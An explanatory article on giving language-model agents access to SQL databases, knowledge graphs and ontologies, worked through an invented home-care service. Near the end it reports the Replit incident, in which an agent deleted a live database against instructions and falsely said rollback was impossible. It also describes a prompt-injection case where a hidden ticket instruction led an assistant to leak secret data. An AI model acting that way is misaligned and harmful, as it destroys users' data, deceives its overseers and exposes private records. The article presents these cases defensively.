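# Connecting Language-Model Agents to Databases, Knowledge Graphs and Ontologies

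## Tables, graphs, ontologies and agents: what each is

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool and continuing from the result. The tool may be a query engine, a program that runs queries against a store of data. The agent can then answer a question in ordinary English with facts it has just fetched. This is usually called grounding, meaning that the answer depends on data from a named source instead of on what the model retained from its training. The stores are much older than language models. Databases hold data in tables, knowledge graphs hold data as linked statements, and ontologies and rules let software draw conclusions from the data.

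The examples use an invented home-care service with three clients, Ada, Ben and Cleo. On 6 December 2026, its manager asks, "How many clients are on an anti-inflammatory?" The right answer is 2.

### What a model's memory lacks

No model can answer the manager's question from memory, because nobody published Ada's prescriptions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more generally that training data are a finite snapshot while the number of facts keeps growing, so some facts are always missing. Models tend to give plausible but made-up answers to questions about those facts.

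The snapshot also has a date, called the knowledge cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives the reported cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5 as September 2024 and notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no publicly stated cutoff. Ada started on ibuprofen in November 2026, more than two years after GPT-5's cutoff. Newer models have later cutoffs, but a service whose records change every week will always have records newer than the model's cutoff.

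A model can even give answers that were already out of date at its training cutoff, which *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls stale recall. The paper reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small, old model with a September 2022 cutoff, named Tuchel as the coach of the football club PSG in 2026. The coach was Luis Enrique, and Tuchel had left before the cutoff.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 unchanging public facts from Wikipedia, which ought to be the easy case. They collected eight responses to every question. They counted a fact as encoded if a model supplied it in more than half of its gradable responses when given the passage that led up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model answered each of four plain questions correctly in more than half of its gradable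 responses. Two of the questions ran in the article's direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two ran in reverse ("Who played their first gig there?").

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent. When they could reason at length before answering, they still could not recall 11 to 12 percent. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6 percent of the facts it had encoded from the most visited fifth of pages, and 63.3 percent of those from the least visited fifth.

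The four-question standard is strict, so these figures overstate how often a single question goes wrong, and stronger models have appeared since. But the test also favoured memory, because every fact in it was public and stable, whereas a client's medication is private and may change. GPT-5 also directly recalled fewer encoded facts on reverse questions (74 percent) than on forward ones (82.9 percent). A database doesn't have this weakness, because it answers "what does Ada take?" and "who takes ibuprofen?" from the same rows.

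The manager also wants a count. The service's records don't contain the answer, 2, so even a model that had memorised every row would have to calculate it.

### The records as tables

A relational database keeps its data in tables; the tutorial for PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, explains that "relation" is essentially the mathematical word for a table. Every column has a fixed meaning and every row records one thing. The home-care service has two tables. The table `medication` has a row for each course of treatment:

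| client | drug | start_date | end_date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | warfarin | 2026-01-10 | |
| Ada | ibuprofen | 2026-11-02 | |
| Ben | ibuprofen | 2026-09-01 | 2026-10-01 |
| Ben | naproxen | 2026-11-15 | |
| Cleo | paracetamol | 2026-11-20 | |

The `drug` table classifies drugs. NSAIDs are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, and anticoagulants slow blood clotting.

| name | class | broader_class |
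|---|---|---|
| ibuprofen | NSAID | anti-inflammatory |
| naproxen | NSAID | anti-inflammatory |
| warfarin | anticoagulant | |
| paracetamol | | |

A primary key is a column, or a set of columns, whose values identify exactly one row. In the `drug` table, the name is enough. In `medication`, the client is not enough because Ada has two rows, and client plus drug would fail if Ben went back to ibuprofen. Client, drug and start date together are enough. The names here stand in for client numbers, since two clients in a real service may share a name. A foreign key is a column whose values point to the key of another table, as `drug` in the `medication` table points to `name` in the `drug` table. A join follows that pointer and puts the matching rows side by side. The schema lists the tables, their columns and how they connect.

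The schema does not specify what a blank `end_date` means. At this service, staff add a row the day a client begins a drug and fill in the end date the day the client stops, so a blank means the client still takes it. Some organisations record such conventions in a semantic layer, a maintained description of what the data mean that sits between the store and its users.

SQL is the standard language for querying tables. This query answers the manager:

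```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT m.client)
FROM medication AS m
JOIN drug AS d ON d.name = m.drug
WHERE d.broader_class = 'anti-inflammatory'
  AND m.end_date IS NULL;
```

The query is easiest to follow from the second line. `FROM` starts with the five rows of `medication` and gives the table the short name `m`. `JOIN` extends each row with the row for its drug, so Ben's naproxen row gains "NSAID" and "anti-inflammatory". `ON` specifies which columns must match. `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet its conditions. The condition on `broader_class` leaves Ada's ibuprofen, Ben's ibuprofen and Ben's naproxen. `IS NULL` requires a blank end date, so it removes Ben's ibuprofen, which ended on 1 October. `SELECT` returns the number of different clients in the two remaining rows. `DISTINCT` makes no difference today, but it would if Ada took two anti-inflammatories at once.

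Small changes to the query can make its result wrong. Replacing `broader_class` with `class` gives 0, because the `class` column holds "NSAID". Counting rows instead of clients and leaving out the end date gives 3. The database reports no error in either case. A query that runs and returns a plausible result but answers a different question is a silent error.

If only the end-date condition is left out, the query returns 2 on the data of 6 December, which happens to be right. On 15 October the same query would have returned 1, although no client was on an anti-inflammatory then. Benchmarks commonly run a generated query alongside a gold query, which is assumed to be correct, and report execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the two results agree. The faulty query would pass this test on the 6 December data.

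### The records as a graph

A knowledge graph stores data as triples, which are statements with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Ada takes ibuprofen". Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, acknowledge that the term's definition is contentious and define it broadly as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, whose nodes stand for things and whose edges stand for relations between them. Triples form a web because the value of one can be the subject of another. For example, "Ada takes ibuprofen" links to "ibuprofen is an NSAID".

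The best-known standard for triples is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). RDF names things with global identifiers that look like web addresses, so two organisations can refer to the same drug and merge their data (W3C, *RDF 1.2 Primer*, 2026).

A triple cannot record when it was true, which is a problem for a statement like "Ben takes ibuprofen" that was true in September and is false now. The primer shows how to annotate a triple, using the example of Bob, who has been interested in the Mona Lisa since 4 October 1998. But this feature is part of RDF 1.2, and W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) was still a candidate for standardisation in April 2026. An older method, which Hogan and colleagues also describe, works in every version. It represents each instance of the relation, such as a course of treatment, as a node and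 attaches the details to that node.

```turtle
:course1 :client :Ada ;  :drug :warfarin ;    :start "2026-01-10" .
:course2 :client :Ada ;  :drug :ibuprofen ;   :start "2026-11-02" .
:course3 :client :Ben ;  :drug :ibuprofen ;   :start "2026-09-01" ;
         :end "2026-10-01" .
:course4 :client :Ben ;  :drug :naproxen ;    :start "2026-11-15" .
:course5 :client :Cleo ; :drug :paracetamol ; :start "2026-11-20" .
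```

:ibuprofen a :NSAID .
:naproxen  a :NSAID .
:warfarin  a :Anticoagulant .
:NSAID rdfs:subClassOf :AntiInflammatory .
```

This is Turtle, a text format for RDF. A semicolon means that the next triple has the same subject, and `a` is short for "is a member of the class". The listing contains 20 triples. It leaves out the opening lines that expand the short names into full identifiers, and it writes dates as plain text, whereas a working system would mark them as dates. The graph has no triple for an empty table cell, so `:course5` has no `:end` triple. The graph also stores the fact that NSAIDs are anti-inflammatories only once, while the `drug` table repeats it for each NSAID. A third table would remove that repetition but require another join.

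SPARQL is to RDF what SQL is to tables. W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013) made the present form a standard, and the later draft, W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2025), keeps the features that the manager's question needs:

```sparql
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?client) AS ?clients)
WHERE {
  ?course :client ?client ;
          :drug ?drug .
  ?drug a/rdfs:subClassOf* :AntiInflammatory .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?course :end ?date }
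}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables. The part in braces is a pattern, and the engine finds every way of filling in the variables that turns the pattern into triples in the graph. The first two lines of the pattern match all five courses, each with its client and its drug.

The line after them uses a property path. *ARQ Property Paths*, Apache's documentation for one SPARQL engine, defines this as a possible route through a graph between two nodes. Here the route goes from a drug to its class (`a`) and then (`/`) up zero or more subclass steps (`rdfs:subClassOf*`). From ibuprofen it leads to `:NSAID` and on to `:AntiInflammatory`. From warfarin it reaches only `:Anticoagulant`, and from paracetamol it leads nowhere. Three courses match, the same three as in SQL. `FILTER NOT EXISTS` removes any course that has an end date, in this case `:course3`, and `SELECT` counts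 the different clients, which again gives 2.

If someone put another class between NSAIDs and anti-inflammatories, the path would still work, but the SQL query would not, because it depends on a column that holds exactly the second level up. A recursive SQL query can climb a hierarchy of any depth, but it takes more code.

### Classes, ontologies and rules

Unlike the rest, the last four triples describe drugs in general and not anyone's treatment. A class is a group of things of one kind, such as `:NSAID`, and a property is a named relation, such as `:client`. If one class is a subclass of another, every member of the first is a member of the second. A reasoner is a program that draws conclusions by fixed logical steps. Given "naproxen is an NSAID" and "NSAIDs are anti-inflammatories", it concludes that naproxen is an anti-inflammatory. If that conclusion is added to the graph, the SPARQL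 query no longer needs its path and can match `?drug a :AntiInflammatory` directly.

An ontology is a formal account of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. The four triples are a very small ontology. Larger ones are usually written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which can also state, for instance, that two classes have no members in common. Hogan and colleagues stress that an ontology records a convention. For example, one ontology may allow an event only one venue, in which case the Olympics are not an event, while another may allow several. Similarly, the home-care service must decide whether a client who uses ibuprofen gel for a sore knee is "on an anti-inflammatory". It can't decide this from pharmacology alone, and its count of clients on anti-inflammatories depends on the decision.

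Reasoners use the definitions in an ontology to infer new facts, but people who come from databases often mistake these definitions for checks. Suppose the ontology gives `:client` the range `:Client`, meaning that the value of the property belongs to that class. If a clerk swaps two fields and enters ibuprofen as the client, a reasoner infers that ibuprofen is a client. It finds a contradiction only if the ontology also states that no drug is a client. Graph builders who want to reject bad entries write separate constraints called shapes.

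A rule has an if-part and a then-part. For example, if a client takes an anticoagulant and an NSAID at the same time, then a pharmacist should review the case. Ada takes warfarin and ibuprofen, so she meets the condition. Like an ontology, a rule lets software add facts that nobody entered.

### Cleo, and what a missing fact means

Suppose we want to know whether Cleo takes an NSAID, and her record lists only paracetamol. On a closed-world reading, anything missing from the data is false, so the answer is no. On an open-world reading, a missing fact is only unknown, and Cleo may have bought ibuprofen at a chemist's without telling anyone. Whether paracetamol is itself an NSAID is also unknown on this reading, because the data contain no triple that excludes it from the NSAIDs.

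Many classical database systems use the closed reading, as Hogan and colleagues note, and OWL uses the open one. New data also affect the two differently. If a nurse finds the ibuprofen on Monday and records it, the closed reading's earlier answer of "none" turns out to have been wrong, while the open reading's "unknown" becomes "yes" and nobody has to withdraw anything.

If everyone accepts the convention about end dates, the manager's count of 2 means that exactly two clients are on an anti-inflammatory under the closed reading, but at least two under the open reading, since Cleo might be a third. OWL also does not assume that different names refer to different things, so unless the graph states that Ada and Ben are two people, an OWL reasoner can conclude only that at least one client is on an anti-inflammatory.

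Whether data is read under a closed-world or open-world assumption depends on the program that uses it, not on whether it is stored as a table or a graph. A query with `FILTER NOT EXISTS` makes the closed-world assumption when it treats the lack of an `:end` triple as proof that a course continues. An OWL reasoner would not draw that conclusion from the same triples, and one system can include both the query and the reasoner.

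The local closed-world assumption is a compromise that treats chosen parts of the data as complete and leaves the rest open. The service could treat its record of the medicines its own nurses hand out as complete. It could then say firmly that its nurses give Cleo no NSAID, but whether she takes one at all would remain unknown. The first answer is enough for an invoice, but not for deciding whether warfarin is safe for her.

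### The agent's loop and the two meanings of "context"

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates models that rely on their own parameters from models that consult outside sources while they produce an answer. An agent belongs to the second kind, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". With the manager's question, the loop might run like this:

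1. The model starts with the question and a description of the query tool. It calls the tool to list the tables and columns.
2. The engine returns the schema. The model writes a query that looks for "anti-inflammatory" in the column `class`.
3. The engine returns 0. The model asks which values `class` and `broader_class` contain.
4. The engine returns them, and "anti-inflammatory" turns up only under `broader_class`.
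5. The model corrects the query, gets 2 and answers the manager.

A system that wrote one query and stopped would have told the manager "none". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods that alternate reasoning with tool calls, which it describes as better at correcting themselves than one-shot methods. It also advises builders to let the agent observe failures and try to recover. But a result of 0 doesn't trigger an error message, and nothing in the loop forces the agent to take the third step. A model that took the 0 at face value would have made a silent error even with access to the database.

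The loop does leave a record. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) describes an agent that studies language by querying large collections of text. The system logs every call with its parameters and result, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the agent had observed a pattern in the texts or made it up from its training. With such a log, the manager can trace the 2 to a specific query and the day it ran.

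The prompt context is everything the model receives as input at a given step: the instructions, the question, the schema and the results so far. Anthropic warns that a model's recall of its context gets worse as the context grows. This is one reason for an agent to send targeted queries instead of loading whole tables, although a table of three clients would have little effect on recall.

Computer scientists gave "context" a different meaning long before that. *Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) defines it as any information that can characterise the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. Its example is an indoor tour guide on a mobile device. Whether the visitor has companions is context, because it may change which sites they want to see, but the weather is not, because it makes no difference indoors. This is situational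 context, and the field of context-aware computing builds systems that adapt to it. A reminder system uses situational context when it holds back Ben's naproxen alert because he is asleep.

*Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) treats the two meanings of "context" as stages of one history, with Dey's work in the first stage and language-capable agents in the second. That view has some merit, but in a working system, information can be situational context without being prompt context. That Ben is asleep is situational context whether or not any model has the information. It becomes prompt context only when part of the system, such as a sensor feed or a query, puts it into the text the model works from.

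## Choosing the store and the access the agent gets

The simplest way to supply an agent with data is to paste it into the prompt before the model starts. Otherwise the agent has to fetch what it needs, either as passages of text that resemble the question or as the result of a query. The model may write that query, or a programmer may have written it in advance. The choice of method affects which questions the agent can answer exactly, how much each answer costs and how much damage a mistake can do.

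### Pasting the data in, or retrieving passages

The home-care service's `medication` table has five rows, so pasting all of it into the prompt is a good design. The model has every record, and there is no query to get wrong. But the model has to process the whole table for every question and do any counting itself. As the table grows, each question requires more processing, and eventually the data no longer fit in the prompt.

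In *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the average number of goals per tournament across 22 football World Cups, using their Wikipedia pages. Only eight tournaments fitted into the prompt, and the model answered 119.25 when the correct average was 123.64. Some newer models accept a million tokens (word fragments) or more, enough for all 22 pages, but years of care notes can exceed that limit too.

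The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which retrieves passages by similarity. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It also embeds the question and gives the model a fixed number of the closest passages. In the World Cup test, the retrieved passages covered 13 of the 22 tournaments, and the model's answer was 133.8.

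Retrieval suits questions that a passage can answer, such as what a nurse wrote about Ada's fall. Even then, it can fetch text about the wrong person. Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, asked what supply-chain risks the drug company Moderna had disclosed. The eight closest passages all discussed supply-chain risks, but they came from other companies, including Nvidia. The same question had worked on one month of company filings but failed on a year of them. Amin expects a filter on the company's official identifier would very likely fix this. The equivalent for the home-care service is to search only Ada's notes when the question is about her.

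### Why a total needs a query

Suppose the service also has a table of visits, with the length of each in minutes. Three clients who each get three visits a day produce about 10,000 rows in three years. The manager asks how many hours of care the service has given in that time.

The answer is the sum of 10,000 numbers, one for each visit. If each passage describes one visit, a retriever that returns the 20 most similar passages gives the model only 20 of those numbers. A better ranking wouldn't help, because every visit belongs in the total. Even with 50 visits in each passage, the retriever would return only a tenth of the visits.

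Estimating from the 20 visits doesn't work well either. If the 10,000 visits average 45 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15, the true total is about 7,500 hours. The mean of a random sample of 20 has a standard error of 15/√20, or about 3.4 minutes, which becomes an error of roughly 560 hours over 10,000 visits. The retriever's 20 visits are also not a random sample, and the agent can't tell from them that there were 10,000 visits.

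In SQL the question takes one line:

```sql
SELECT SUM(minutes) / 60.0 FROM visit;
```

The database engine reads every row and returns only the total to the model. Retrieval could provide that total only if someone had already calculated it and written it in a document.

Amin gave one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, three kinds of access to a year of US company filings: SQL over tables, the eight passages most similar to the question out of 508,714, and a graph built from the filings' metadata. Five of the 20 questions asked for counts or rankings across all companies, such as which audit firm serves the most. The model attempted each question three times. On these five, it passed all 15 attempts with SQL, 6 with the graph and none with retrieved passages, where it said it could not answer instead of guessing. With the graph, it correctly named Delaware as the most common home of subsidiaries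 but put the number there at 2,415 instead of 62,504, because its query had counted them company by company.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*, got a similar result with 755 questions about solar-cell research and a small open model. With passages alone, the model scored zero on every question that asked for a list, a maximum or a count. With read-only SQL as well, it scored between 40 and 67 percent on them. The comparison favours SQL, because the researchers computed the correct answers from the same table that the model queried. Even so, the model got most of the counts wrong. SQL computes exactly what the query specifies, but the model can write the wrong query. On questions about trends, for instance, it often used an average where the question required a median, because the database had no built-in median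 function.

SQL also did badly on Amin's questions that named a person and asked about the companies where that person was a director or officer. It passed none of 15 attempts, and six of its answers were confidently false because the query had matched a surname that several people shared. The graph passed 14 of 15. It first looked up the person's official identifier, then used that instead of the name in every later step. An SQL system that required the identifier should avoid many of the same errors. Amin wrote both the questions and the graph, and each group had only five questions, so the exact scores matter less than the kinds of error.

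### Free queries, prewritten functions and virtual graphs

With free SQL, the model may write any query that its account allows. This is the most flexible way to access tables, and it suits questions nobody foresaw, such as whether Ben's visits run longer at weekends. The typical failure is a query that runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer. Queries can also be slow. One generated query in Amin's test took 274 seconds because it joined large tables before narrowing them down.

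Letting the agent write its own SPARQL gives it the same freedom over a knowledge graph. This is convenient when answering a question means climbing a class hierarchy or following a chain of links of unknown length. However, a misspelled property in SPARQL usually matches nothing, and the agent may report "none". In SQL, a misspelled column stops the query with an error.

A prewritten function removes most of this freedom. A programmer writes and tests the query once, and the model supplies only the parameters:

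```sql
-- count_clients_on(drug_class, on_date)
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT m.client)
FROM medication AS m
JOIN drug AS d ON d.name = m.drug
WHERE (d.class = :drug_class OR d.broader_class = :drug_class)
  AND m.start_date <= :on_date
  AND (m.end_date IS NULL OR m.end_date > :on_date);
```

The function returns 2 for "anti-inflammatory" and 6 December 2026, and correctly returns 0 for 15 October. The model can't leave out the end-date condition, because the function already contains it. The model can still call the wrong function or pass the wrong class. A good function rejects a class that doesn't exist instead of returning 0. The main drawback is that programmers have to write another function for every new kind of question, and a long list of similar functions makes it harder for the model to pick the right one.

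Some organisations want to ask questions in the terms of an ontology although their data are in tables. They can copy the tables into a graph, but then they have to keep the copy up to date. A virtual graph avoids the copy. The open-source system Ontop accepts a SPARQL query, translates it into SQL and runs that on the existing database. It relies on a mapping, which a person writes, from table rows to triples:

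```
target  :course/{client}/{drug}/{start_date}
            :client :{client} ; :drug :{drug} ; :end {end_date} .
source  SELECT client, drug, start_date, end_date FROM medication
```

The `source` line selects rows, and the `target` lines describe the triples each row represents. A row with a blank `end_date` produces no `:end` triple. Ontop can translate a SPARQL query for clients who have had a course of ibuprofen into something like `SELECT client FROM medication WHERE drug = 'ibuprofen'`. It can also use an ontology's subclasses when translating, so a query for anti-inflammatories finds naproxen.

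A virtual graph computes exact totals over current data, but a mistake in the mapping affects every query that uses it. Suppose the identifier in the first line left out the start date, and Ben went back to ibuprofen in January. His old and new courses would become one node, with the old end date attached. A query for courses without an end date would then miss the course he had just started. Long chains of links can also translate into slow SQL, and a translator may not support every feature of SPARQL.

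### Graphs that a model extracts from documents

Much of what an organisation knows exists only as text, such as nurses' notes and letters from families. A language model can turn this text into triples, which form a graph that a system can search. The best-known system of this kind is Microsoft's GraphRAG. According to *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), GraphRAG prompts a model to extract things and the relations between them, groups closely connected things into "communities" and writes a summary of each community. It can then use these summaries to answer a broad question about the whole collection, such as what worries families raise most often.

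It is less clear how much the graph itself contributes. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison of GraphRAG's community summaries with summaries made without a graph. Judges found both more comprehensive than similarity retrieval, but an analysis of the claims in the answers found no significant difference between the two summary methods. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compared seven graph systems with plain retrieval. Plain retrieval did as well or better on simple facts, while the graph systems did better on complex reasoning and summaries.

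Later systems put more work into cleaning the graph. *RAGU* (2026) criticises single-pass extraction for producing noisy and duplicated entries, and adds a separate stage to consolidate them. Mo and colleagues' own system has a model merge different names for the same thing, such as "New York City" and "NYC". If "Ada" and "Mrs A." are separate nodes, the graph doesn't connect the facts about her. *Less is More* (2025) argues formally that without such merging, graph retrieval does no better than ordinary retrieval.

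A precise query over an extracted graph can still return a wrong answer, because the graph may contain extraction errors. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026) sorted typical extraction errors into types in *Don't Worry About Quality*. One is lost negation, where a sentence reporting that a study did not link a drug to strokes becomes a triple that links them. Another is a dropped qualifier, such as a date. For example, a nurse's note might read, "Cleo asked about ibuprofen but did not take any." If the model extracts "Cleo takes ibuprofen", a correct SPARQL query for clients on an anti-inflammatory will wrongly include Cleo. Someone would have to check the note to find the mistake, because the query itself is correct.

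Measured accuracy at extracting data from text varies widely with the model, the text and the definition of an error. *Beyond Tables* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on turning long documents into relational tables. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the model extracted. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 75 overall. It scored 72 on the tables that record relations, even when given the correct list of people and things in advance. The documents were synthetic, and stronger models have appeared since.

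Smaller models do worse. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model extract a medical graph from diabetes papers. The graph scored 40 percent for factuality, or 56 percent after cleaning. Their own specialised method scored 70 percent before cleaning, and they advise against using graphs generated by language models in medicine or law. They had a reason to stress the weakness of the model they were comparing against their own method, but *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) also found that models of up to 32 billion parameters, given a basic prompt, scored no higher than about 50 on a strict F1 measure.

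*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports the most favourable figure, with problems in only 2.4 percent of 6,014 extracted triples. More than half of the problem triples were loosely supported by the text rather than plainly false. But the figure doesn't count facts the model failed to extract, which can be numerous. When Mo and colleagues checked for 15 facts from each of 100 articles, GraphRAG's graphs contained enough to recover 48 percent of them, and their own system's graphs 66 percent. Those graphs date from early 2025 or before, so current models may well capture more.

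Even a low error rate can make a count wrong. If 2.4 percent of triples are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 triples are all correct is 0.976^100, or about 9 percent. That can be acceptable for a rough overview of a large collection, but not for a list of clients who take warfarin. Human checking helps, and *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier by displaying the extracted facts in a table beside the original passages.

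A table may be enough for counting across documents that share a form. Koshorek and colleagues extracted one row from each of 350 invented hotel descriptions and queried the table with SQL. A judging model accepted 90 percent of the answers when people had designed the columns, which took a few hours, and 52 percent when a model had designed them. Similarity retrieval scored 33 percent and pasted text 47 percent. The agent in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) doesn't use a table. It retrieves and checks passages until it judges the evidence complete.

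### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now send requests to databases and other stores through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Before MCP, developers typically wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a database. With MCP, the owner of a database runs one server program, and any application that supports the protocol can connect through it.

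To answer the manager's question, the application first requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the parameters it accepts. For example, `count_clients_on` takes a class and a date. The application adds this information to the prompt context. The model then produces a request to call `count_clients_on` with "anti-inflammatory" and "2026-12-06", and the application passes the request to the server. The server runs the query under its own database account and returns 2, which the application adds to the prompt context.

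MCP standardises the messages, but it doesn't make a query correct or safe. A server can offer one narrow function or a tool that runs any SQL, and both are valid MCP. It can label a tool read-only, but the label is only a hint, and the database account the tool uses may still have permission to delete data. The server's descriptions and results also become text that the model reads, so connecting to a server means trusting whoever runs it.

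### Limiting what the agent can read and spend

The most dependable way to limit an agent is to restrict its database account's permissions. An agent with a read-only account can't delete a table, even if the model misunderstands its task. Amin's system also uses a text filter that rejects SQL containing words such as `INSERT` or `DELETE`. Such a filter is a useful extra check but weak on its own, because a `SELECT` can call a stored function that changes data. A filter that looks for `GRANT` may also block a harmless search for the word "grant".

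Often an agent should also read only some of the rows. If a nurse is responsible for Ada alone, an agent that works for that nurse has no business reading Ben's record. Row-level security in PostgreSQL enforces this inside the database:

```sql
ALTER TABLE medication ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_clients ON medication
  FOR SELECT TO nurses
  USING (client IN (SELECT client FROM assignment
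                    WHERE nurse = current_user));
```

The table `assignment` lists each nurse's clients. PostgreSQL adds the condition in the last two lines to whatever query the model writes. `current_user` is the account that runs the query, so the agent must connect under the nurse's own account, not a shared one. Some systems instead keep a shared account and store the nurse's name in a session setting. This is risky if the model can write any SQL, because it may be able to change the setting. Table owners and administrators bypass the policy by default, so the agent should have neither role.

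Row-level security can itself cause a silent error. If this nurse asks how many clients are on an anti-inflammatory, the database returns 1 because it hides Ben's rows. The agent should answer "one of your clients", which it can do only if its instructions include the fact that it can't see every client's rows.

Limits on query time and result size need similar care. Amin's live service stops any query after 45 seconds, which would have cut off the one that took 274. Row limits are trickier. Amin found that when a model capped a query that joined companies to their subsidiaries, one company with hundreds of subsidiaries could fill the whole result. The model then reported that the other companies had none. Amin's system now raises the cap to 2,000 rows and passes on at most six rows per company. A tool should also flag truncated results, for instance by returning "first 50 of 3,120 rows".

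### Approving and undoing changes

Writing is riskier than reading, since a wrong answer can be corrected but a wrong change may spread before anyone notices. Suppose a nurse tells the agent that Ada stopped ibuprofen today, and the model writes:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE medication SET end_date = '2026-12-06'
WHERE client = 'Ada' AND end_date IS NULL
RETURNING client, drug, end_date;
```

The query doesn't name the drug, so it also ends Ada's warfarin. `BEGIN` opens a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only when someone commits it. `RETURNING` lists the changed rows, and the nurse sees two when she expected one. `ROLLBACK` then cancels both changes. Anyone who approves a change should see these rows and not just the model's description, which here would probably have read "ended Ada's ibuprofen".

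Keeping a transaction open until a nurse approves the change can block other users. A busy system would do better to save the proposed change, wait for approval, and check that the row is still the same before applying the change. A prewritten function is safer still, since one that requires the client, the drug and the start date can change only one row. Some systems also check each proposed action against a set of rules before running it.

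`ROLLBACK` works only before the change is committed. After that, recovery depends on backups or a history of earlier values, and restoring a backup cannot unsend a message the agent has already sent to a pharmacist.

An incident in July 2025 showed why these limits belong in the database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the prompt, so the agent could still delete the data.

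### Stored text that carries instructions

An agent reads instructions and data as one stream of text, and a model can mistake one for the other. Anyone who can write to the store may therefore be able to influence the agent by putting instructions there, which is called prompt injection. At the home-care service, relatives might send messages through a website, and a message could contain a sentence addressed to the agent instead of the staff. When a nurse asks the agent to summarize new messages, that sentence enters its prompt.

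The security firm General Analysis demonstrated the danger in mid-2025 on a test system that used the database service Supabase. A customer's support ticket contained hidden instructions. When a developer's coding assistant, connected through MCP, read the ticket, it copied secret data from another table into the ticket's thread, where the customer could see it. The assistant's account bypassed row-level security and could write to the database. If the account had been subject to row-level security, a suitable policy would have hidden the secret table, and a read-only account could not have posted the data in the thread.

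The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send data out, which together let an attacker steal the data. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft. For example, an agent that reads relatives' messages could have access only to those messages and no tool for sending anything. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the data helps somewhat but does not always work.

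### From the question to the store

A system that answers several kinds of question has to send each one to the right place. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) describes a system that sends "how many" questions to SQL and descriptive questions to passage retrieval. Where the answer is, and whether it is already written down or has to be computed, is a better guide than the question's wording, which is useful but unreliable. For example, the answer to "How many times a day should Ada do her exercises?" is a sentence in her care plan, not a count of rows.

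| Type of question | Example | Store | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a few facts that every conversation uses | "What are the office hours?" | Short text | Paste it into the prompt |
| A passage states the answer | "What did the nurse write about Ada's fall?" | Documents labelled by client | Similarity retrieval, limited to Ada's documents |
| A count or total that people ask for regularly | "How many clients are on an anti-inflammatory?" | Tables | Prewritten function |
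| A count or total that nobody foresaw | "Are Ben's visits longer at weekends?" | Tables | Free SQL through a read-only account with a time limit |
| Follows classes or links to an unknown depth | "Who takes any kind of anticoagulant?" | Knowledge graph | Free SPARQL with a time limit, or a function if the question recurs |
| Uses an ontology's terms, but the data are in tables | "Who takes any kind of anticoagulant?", asked of the existing database | Tables with a mapping | Virtual graph |
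| Asks for themes across many documents | "What worries do families raise?" | Summaries or an extracted graph | Retrieval with links to the original text |
| A count of facts that exist only in text | "How many clients fell this year?" | Table extracted from the notes and checked by a person | SQL, with the source passages attached |
| Changes a record | "Ada stopped ibuprofen today." | Tables | Function that changes one row, after a person approves it |

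## From a question to an SQL query

An agent with free access to a database has to turn the user's English into SQL, a task called text-to-SQL. Most systems find the relevant tables and columns, look up how the database stores the values in the question, draft a query, run it, repair it and sometimes choose among several drafts.

### From hand-written grammars to agents

Software could answer some English questions from a database long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR, which answered geologists' questions about rock samples from the Apollo missions. Later that decade, LIFER/LADDER answered questions about US Navy ships, such as which ship near Naples had a doctor on board. Its programmers wrote a semantic grammar, a set of sentence patterns with slots for specific kinds of things, such as ships or ports. This worked well for sentences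 that fitted a pattern, but each new database or phrasing needed more patterns.

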